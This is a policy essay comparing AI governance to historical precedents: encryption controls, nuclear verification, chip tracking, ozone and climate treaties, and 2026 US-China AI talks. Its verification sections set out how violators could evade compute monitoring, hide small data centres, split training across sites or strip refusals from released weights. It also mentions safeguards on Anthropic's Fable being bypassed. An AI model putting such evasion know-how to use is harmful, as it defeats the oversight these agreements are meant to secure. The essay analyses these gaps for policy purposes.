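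Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, although the NSA's most important targets could still get it. A similar delay might be more useful for AI if the danger came mostly from careless or unskilled people who wouldn't go to much trouble to get a model. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so we can't infer from the National Research Council's verdict whether to welcome the spread of a model that can break into other people's systems.

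### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down its Fable and Mythos models. It did so after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic said the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* objects that officials forced the company to withdraw a product that millions were using, without publicly explaining why.

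The EFF, a digital rights group, compares such restrictions to the encryption controls it fought in the 1990s, when it helped establish that "code is speech" under the First Amendment. The comparison may hold legally, but it is weaker in practice because nobody could withdraw PGP, whereas Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers and could shut both models down at once. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore a better guide to published weights than to closed models. Even for a closed model, the value of a ban depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

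According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated. The exemption protects free access to information, but it could also free a company that published its model weights from controls that a more cautious rival would have to obey.

### Harms that became costly to correct

Vermeer notes that people have worried about AI's risks to human safety and national security since the field began. The internet's founders thought about privacy and information security, but the wider dangers became clear only after millions of people depended on their design.

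Vermeer sees this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to predict. Once the harms are obvious, changing the technology is expensive. For example, a different design for the domain name system might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the web.

Section 230 shows the same problem in law. *Establishing Legal Incentives to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Sunderland and Jones, 2026) describes how Congress wanted to protect early forums and chatrooms, but courts came to apply the law to the way large companies design their products. In one case, four men raped a 15-year-old boy after meeting him through the dating app Grindr. The lawsuit alleged that the app matched minors with nearby adults and lacked basic safeguards. The court dismissed the suit under Section 230 before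 anyone could find out what the company knew.

Courts have begun to narrow Section 230's protection. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the law is only a defence against liability and does not prevent a lawsuit from going ahead, as Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* explain. That may help people with serious claims, but a small site could run out of money defending itself against a weak one. Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, warns that small, well-managed communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats. A reform aimed at the biggest platforms could therefore remove some of their competitors.

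Open entry didn't prevent those platforms from becoming dominant. Chris Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told the same panel as Greenstein that the 1996 law had no guardrails against consolidation, and that Congress never passed comprehensive privacy protections to go with it.

### What existing law can do

Defenders of open entry reply that many laws already apply to AI. The R Street Institute points to 441 federal agencies and to laws on consumer protection and civil rights. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the email, and an employer can break the same law by using a biased hiring program as by relying on a biased manager. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, Thierer favours enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards that aren't legally binding.

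Competition law has opened markets before. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing American patents for free, and Greenstein says a wave of innovation followed. But the settlement came seven years after the government sued, which is a very long time in AI.

Existing law probably works best against familiar harms with identifiable victims. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) say it is generally accepted that Section 230 doesn't protect companies that provide generative AI. People are already suing such companies for defamation and wrongful death.

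Shapiro, however, wants protection like Section 230 for AI systems that use other people's content, because he fears that each would otherwise become "a lawsuit magnet". This weakens the case for open entry. If companies don't need permission to release a model and victims can't sue them afterwards, they have little reason to be careful.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. And if a criminal abroad misuses an open-weight model, victims may be unable to sue the criminal or prove that the developer was liable.

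Some defenders of open entry accept that frontier models need a separate law. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes a licensing system but proposes that Congress pass a law on frontier model safety, with clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian control. Schonander and MacCarthy would pair a narrow law on catastrophic risks with another that affirms consumer protection. Both proposals would leave most of AI open to anyone, as OpenAI's founders also proposed in 2023. They differ from the founders' proposal mainly in what they would require of developers whose models are powerful enough to fall under the special rules.

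## Is there a physical input that can be controlled?

Special rules for the most powerful AI models are of little use unless governments can find out who is building them. Nuclear inspectors can find out who might be building a bomb because every bomb needs uranium or plutonium. Governments had no comparable material to track in the biology laboratories of the 1970s, and export controls couldn't keep strong encryption from people who wanted it.

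The case for applying the nuclear precedent to AI depends on three conditions. Dangerous models must continue to require large numbers of specialised chips. Governments must be able to locate those chips and check what they are being used for. Developers must also keep the finished weights to themselves, since anyone with a copy can skip the training. The argument that AI is more like biotechnology or encryption requires only one of these conditions to fail.

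### Chips and uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues give three reasons for controlling chips besides the concentrated supply chain: large clusters are easy to notice, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, and officials can measure computing power. The table compares chips with uranium.

| Property | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
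| Suppliers | Mines in many countries; 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use good on the exporters' list | One maker of the most advanced lithography machines; one dominant chip manufacturer |
| Detectability | Radioactive; enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect | No radiation, but big sites need a lot of power and cooling |
| Whether use consumes it | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No; a chip can train one model after another |
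| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, which changes little | Tens of thousands of chips for a frontier model, but fewer each year for a model of fixed ability |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |

The best argument for chips as a controllable input is that they have few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that this dominance is temporary, because an export cartel works only while outsiders can't make the goods themselves, and a ban gives Chinese companies a strong reason to learn how. They think controls give a government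 time, which it then has to use well.

Smugglers also evade controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because chips last for years, someone could build a large cluster from several small shipments.

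A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The centrifuge enriches uranium and the chip processes data, and neither is used up in doing so. This makes an inspector's job harder. An inspector who finds all of a country's enriched uranium in the declared store knows that nobody is making a bomb with it, but one who finds all of a company's chips in the declared data centre must still check whether they are training a forbidden model.

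The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a trained model can be copied. Published information about bomb design has seldom been enough to give a country the bomb, because the material is so hard to get. But released model weights would let someone with a moderate knowledge of machine learning skip most of the computing needed to train a model.

### Checking what the chips do

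In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states checked compliance with nuclear agreements that prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. The strongest system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, although earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations, as in Iraq. Baker concludes that, with preparation, checking large-scale AI training could be about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements. Engineers would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments would need to start a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis.

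This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. By Baker's count, states made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. He also notes that nuclear negotiators had seen what the bomb could do, while some of AI's dangers were still speculative when he wrote.

Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six methods that could each provide evidence of compliance:

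- security features inside the chips, which record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure a data centre's power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The sensors would help inspectors verify how a company used its chips. The company declares every job that the chips have run. To check this, inspectors rerun a random part of each job on computers they trust. They then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs account for much less than that, the chips were also doing something else. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's records with the material they find.

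The rerun is difficult because computers round off long decimals, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. An honest company's rerun might fail to match, and a dishonest company could blame rounding for a real discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as using whole numbers. But until engineers have made substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could evade the chip features, the intercepting devices and the sensors. Whistleblowing and interviews could start now, though loyal or frightened employees might say nothing.

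Chip exports might be a good place to try hardware that proves buyers are keeping to their licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that American restrictions extend to several countries that officials suspect of passing chips on to China. Buyers there would have a reason to install the hardware.

Even perfect monitoring of chips would measure only the amount and kind of computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI outcome in advance.

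### Finding a hidden data centre

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, consider locating the chips the part of an agreement most likely to fail. They report that the research organisation Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, mostly by using permits, company documents and satellite images. It had looked only for very large sites. By following sales and ownership, it traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies, though not necessarily to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

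The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts and would be very hard to hide. Detection gets difficult below about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings so small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips would look like a hotel's or a hospital's. A facility with 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't reliably distinguish AI data centres from bitcoin mines, which also draw heavy, steady power.

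The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program found every facility above that size and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but none of these facilities was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

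Whether this matters depends on where an agreement sets its threshold. Governments have often set it at 10^26 operations. Among the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and two only above 10^27. The table gives the author's own estimates of how long a site would take to complete a run, assuming each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum.

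| H100 chips at the site | Can outsiders spot it? | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Almost certainly, unless hidden | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless hidden | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | Probably not | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

On these figures, a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP looks enforceable, because finishing one within a few months would require a site that outsiders could probably see. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would be harder to enforce because the hardware might fit in shipping containers.

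A violator could also spread the work across many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that violators will do this if an agreement prohibits large training runs, and therefore argues for tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Tracking should work for new chips, but it won't find chips sold before the agreement began unless their owners declare them.

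### How long a threshold lasts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose a law covers any training run above 10^26 operations, and that a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 10^27 operations when the law passes. The law then has a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the margin lasts for:

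years = log 10 ÷ log *g*

If the computation required falls threefold each year, the model needs 3.3 × 10^26 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two, and it drops below the threshold after about 2.1 years. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, the model drops below the threshold after about 1.3 years. Once it is below the threshold, the developer can legally build the dangerous model without telling anyone.

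Detection also becomes harder as the computation needed for an ability falls. Each tenfold fall moves the ability one column to the right in the table above. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one. By then 1,000 chips could produce it in a month. Newer chips also use less power for the same work, so the building that houses them would be even harder to spot.

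The yearly fall in the training compute needed to match earlier models is only roughly known. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that puts it between twofold and sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute, and found yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It describes this method as quite unreliable. At these extremes, the tenfold margin would last more than three years or less than five months, which is too wide a range for a legislator to plan around.

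The gains may also be much less regular than a yearly rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which most language models now use. It also finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it may have been only about 20-fold. If progress comes in jumps like the switch to the transformer, a threshold could last for years and then fail soon after a single discovery.

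*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its compute threshold without a new law. Lowering the threshold would keep the law up to date, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Belfield's plan to raise the threshold avoids that problem, but it would no longer control abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. It is hard to see how any compute threshold could keep covering those abilities for long while limiting inspections to large sites.

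### Training, running and release

In the scores based on RAND's table, frontier training matched nuclear technology and released weights matched encryption. The evidence on chips supports the match with nuclear technology, since governments could probably supervise frontier training today if the main powers agreed to.

Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so whether controlling chips can prevent misuse depends on how many copies someone needs to run. A person who wants instructions for making a toxin needs only one copy. Someone who wants thousands of AI agents to do research or attack computer networks needs a large number of chips, which inspectors might find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that if a treaty prohibited certain kinds of AI research, a violator would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model to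 automate that research secretly. Governments could therefore try to stop the violator by blocking access to either one.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also applies to dangerous abilities, a government that supervises only closed models has about four months before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. But companies train open models on the same kinds of chips, so an agreement that also covered their training could lengthen the delay. The four-month gap is therefore a stronger argument against partial controls than against controlling chips at all.

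### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has gained a physical check since Asilomar. Scientists often order the particular pieces of DNA they need from companies that make them chemically. Many of these companies compare each order with the genes of dangerous microbes, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the policy.

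Synthetic DNA has more suppliers than advanced chips do, and some don't screen orders. A customer can also split an order between companies, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. They helped improve the software, though it still missed a few.

DNA is easier to control than chips in one respect. The seller can read the sequence and may recognise a virus, whereas Nvidia can't tell from an order for 10,000 chips what the customer will train. Screening DNA orders also remains useful after a developer has released a model's weights, because someone who gets a recipe for a virus from the model still needs the DNA. It doesn't stop a hacker who uses the same model, because hacking requires no such material.

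### What would change the answer

A realistic trial would do most to strengthen the case for chip controls. Experts could try to hide a training run in a monitored data centre while inspectors tried to find it. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and adversarial tests of this kind, and if inspectors repeatedly succeeded, that would show that the methods work in practice. The case would also be stronger if investigators could account for most of the million or so untraced chips, or if efficiency gains turned out to be small for anyone without a huge cluster.

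The case for biotechnology or encryption as the better precedent would be much stronger if someone trained a near-frontier model on consumer hardware, or on chips scattered across hundreds of small sites. Discovering a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would strengthen it similarly. So would a Chinese factory that could mass-produce competitive chips without ASML or TSMC, unless China had joined the agreement and let inspectors in.

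## Must states agree on the danger before they accept limits?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, so any international limit on frontier AI depends on governments wanting one. People who favour the climate precedent expect governments to want limits once they have the same evidence. People who favour the nuclear precedent think rivals accept limits when each fears what the other might do and both gain from restraint, whatever a scientific panel reports.

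If states need evidence of the danger before they accept limits, governments should focus on assessment now, and an early push for a treaty would probably fail. If fear and interest matter more, a panel could publish excellent reports for decades while companies carried on as before.

### Three timelines

The table compares the nuclear and climate agreements with a third case, the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs, the gases that damaged it, were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

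| Stage | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | August 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1988: governments found the IPCC | 1974: two chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| First attempt at agreement | 1946: the Baruch Plan fails | 1992: the climate convention sets no binding cuts | March 1985: the Vienna Convention provides for research but no cuts |
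| In between | 1957: governments found the IAEA | 1995: the IPCC finds a human influence on the climate | May 1985: British scientists report a hole over Antarctica |
| Main binding limits | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | 1997: Kyoto Protocol (in force 2005) | September 1987: Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) |
| Later | 1972: first limits on American and Soviet missiles | 2015: Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target | 1990: governments agree to phase out CFCs |
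| Years from start to main limits | 23 | 9 | 13 |

The climate figure is too favourable, because scientists had warned about carbon dioxide long before 1988 and Kyoto, which the United States never ratified, limited only industrialised countries. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level, whereas countries have stopped making nearly all the ozone-destroying gases that the Montreal Protocol covers.

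Of these precedents, climate negotiators had the most thorough shared evidence but got the weakest limits. In 1995 the US and other governments approved an IPCC summary that found "a discernible human influence on global climate". Less than two years later, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The senators objected to the economic cost and to China's exemption, and more climate research wouldn't have changed either.

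### Why ozone was easier

Governments agreed on the ozone treaties while scientists were still arguing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the figure to between 2 and 4%. The Antarctic hole surprised researchers, who disagreed about whether chlorine from CFCs, unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused it, so the negotiators in Montreal left it out of their calculations. Scientists announced aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine about two weeks after the signing.

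The Montreal Protocol was acceptable mostly for economic reasons. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In 1986 it supported international limits, having said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also expected stricter rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and developing countries got an extra ten years to comply.

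The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols' costs and benefits for the United States. Montreal would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, while Kyoto would cost $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. Later estimates of climate damage are higher, but these earlier figures help explain why the United States led the Montreal negotiations and abandoned Kyoto.

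The next table adds nuclear weapons and AI. The entries are the author's own judgements, except for the number of AI companies, which comes from Belfield.

| Feature | CFCs, 1987 | Fossil fuels, 1997 | Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small group of chemical companies | Thousands of companies in many countries | Five countries | Five to ten companies, mostly in two countries |
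| Substitutes | In sight, and the same companies could sell them | Mostly expensive | An ally's protection, for some countries | Weaker or more specialised models |
| Cost of limits | Small | Large | Small for a country that didn't want the bomb | Unknown, but large if AI speeds up growth |
| Gain from cheating | Modest profits | Cheaper energy | A weapon that changes how other states behave | Possibly a lasting lead |

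Like CFCs, AI has few producers, but the two have little else in common. DuPont could offer its customers a different gas, while a company that stopped developing frontier models would have nothing equally valuable to sell.

Evidence still mattered for ozone. A 1986 international assessment, to which about 150 scientists contributed, concluded that continued growth in CFCs would thin the ozone layer. Governments broadly accepted this but disputed how much ozone would be lost and how soon. Stronger evidence then helped them move, in only three years, from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to phase them out. Rough agreement that the danger was real was enough for governments to accept the first limits, and assessment was most useful afterwards, when they were deciding whether to tighten them.

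### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments already knew in 1946 what an atomic bomb could do to a city, yet they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. This suggests that shared evidence of a danger is not enough to make states accept limits.

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write. The report argued that inspections alone would be insufficient. It proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work itself, with plants spread across several countries so that none would have a big advantage if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rely on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishment.

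President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, as Williams (2005) recounts. By then he had made several changes:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
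- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would keep a larger role in mining and refining.

The survey was a particular problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating.

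Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm before they could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb. Each side's plan required the other to take the first big risk. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

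*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow considered vital to Soviet survival. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and didn't appear to fear an arms race. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them bargaining power and that their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

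Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

Hatz reports that several scholars contrast today's disagreement about AI with the united response to Hiroshima. People around the world agreed that the bomb was terrible, but the two governments that mattered most, the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by building more bombs. Evidence of a weapon's power can make a government want the weapon. Such evidence helps produce an agreement only if leaders also conclude that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon, or at least if nobody else got it.

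One negotiation can't establish whether states must agree on a danger before they accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and recommend studying how leaders formed their beliefs and strategies, since a single shock could have changed the outcome.

### Proposals that lock in a lead

In a 2025 RAND report that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on fairness. They warn against AI proposals that lock in one nation's lead, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers became vulnerable to each other's weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from collective restraint.

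States do sometimes accept a treaty that locks in another country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this for five countries, and nearly every state joined. Most of those states had no serious weapons programme, and in return they got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons either. The Soviet Union in 1946, by contrast, was already working on a bomb and had the means to finish it. A rival that expects to catch up is therefore the least likely to accept a lasting inequality.

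A worldwide cap on training runs, combined with American controls on chips, would leave American companies with most of the world's computing power and the best existing models. Chinese officials could reasonably see the cap as a way to preserve America's lead, as Stalin's government saw the Baruch Plan. Under a better offer, both countries would give something up at every stage, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that such stages are hard to balance when the two sides disagree about who is ahead.

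*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, presents the SALT agreements of the 1970s as an encouraging precedent. In them, the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces, which shows that bitter rivals can accept limits without trusting each other. But each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, so neither gave up its security by stopping there. Extra nuclear weapons add much less strategic value after that point, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. If another year of AI progress always brings an advantage, two rivals may never reach a level at which both feel safe enough to stop.

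### How far the experts disagree

AI experts haven't reached even the rough agreement that governments had about CFCs. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, which means many respondents thought it very unlikely.

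Debate doesn't seem to narrow the gap much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records, and had them argue about these risks for several months. At the end, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Both exercises took place well before this year's incidents involving AI agents, and opinions may have changed since.

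People also disagree about which danger matters most. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the race is riskier than the uncertain period before anyone builds AGI, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands. A government worried about the nuclear balance might want to limit its rival, while one worried about terrorists might cooperate with that rival against everyone else.

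States may not need to agree exactly on the probabilities, however. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, which would justify a great deal of precaution if a limit required little sacrifice and was likely to work. Governments don't usually reason this way about dangers that may be decades off. But the calculation suggests that someone who accepts the lower estimate could still support limits, and that people may disagree more about the sacrifices involved than about the forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues similarly from a 10% risk, but concedes that the political will for its treaty doesn't yet exist.

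### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In February 2026 the US government rejected global governance of AI, but by September it was discussing the subject at the highest level. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council and Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. By the end of the visit, China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

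The channel addresses a real danger. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would struggle to prove it hadn't ordered the attack, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An investor quoted in the same article asks what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them avoid misunderstandings but didn't limit any weapon. They also banned most nuclear tests that summer, which is some evidence that a scare can quickly lead to limits.

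Progress slowed in the following weeks. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two governments had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

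After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The pledge goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But the accounts don't mention any way to verify it, and Bessent referred to "major military actions" without defining "major". A pledge like this is also easier to make if neither army wants a machine to start a war on its own.

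Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The two positions are compatible if he wants a private deal with China and no role for the UN. He and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

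This year's events have worried both powers, but not yet enough for either to restrict its own frontier models. Both governments now say in public that AI could get out of human control, which is a change. But Bessent also calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that sees its rival's AI as the main danger will want to go faster. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind". He may be right, but American officials were similarly confident about their nuclear lead in 1946.

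That confidence may at least make talking easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, says that believing America is ahead gives Trump more freedom to approve discussions, but he considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Alarm is more widespread among countries without leading AI companies, such as those in the Norway–Finland initiative, but the restrictions they want would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies.

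### Evidence for each side

The best evidence that assessment has to come first would be a government changing its position after a scientific report, without a disaster to prompt it. For example, the United States or China might accept a limit on its own companies and cite the UN panel or Bengio's report as the reason. Evidence would also come from negotiations that failed because delegates disagreed about what frontier models could do, then succeeded once independent tests settled the question.

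The view that limits don't depend on agreement about the danger would gain support if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits while their experts still disagreed about catastrophic risk. The two governments might begin by agreeing to keep dangerous models away from everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in 1968. It would also be strong evidence for this view if the expert panels reached consensus and neither country slowed down, as happened for years with climate change.

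A serious accident would be hard to interpret because it would both provide evidence and cause fear. The terms governments accepted afterwards would be more informative. If they set up a joint investigation and waited for its findings before agreeing on limits, that would support the climate model, while an immediate deal between the two leaders would support the nuclear one.

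## Can safety be shown before release?

Governments that can't agree on international limits can still decide at home whether a company may release a model. The precedents offer two opposite approaches. Regulators of aircraft and medicines require evidence of safety before release, while open entry lets a company release its product first, and everyone learns from what goes wrong. The choice depends largely on how much tests can reveal about a frontier model before the public uses it.

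Prior approval relies on four assumptions:

- The product is well defined, so the regulator knows what it is approving.
- It has a defined use, so the regulator can weigh the risks against a benefit.
- Tests predict how the product will behave in service.
- The product stays the same afterwards, unless the regulator agrees to a change.

An airliner meets all four fairly well. Medicines do less well, since doctors prescribe them for other purposes and trials miss rare side effects, but the approval system still works. Frontier AI has trouble meeting any of the four.

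### One model, several products

A developer can sell different products based on the same weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and is for trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI similarly limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

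A regulator could approve each combination of weights, safeguards and customers separately. The FDA does something similar with ibuprofen, which Americans can buy without a prescription in low doses but not in stronger tablets. Separate approval works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once they are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

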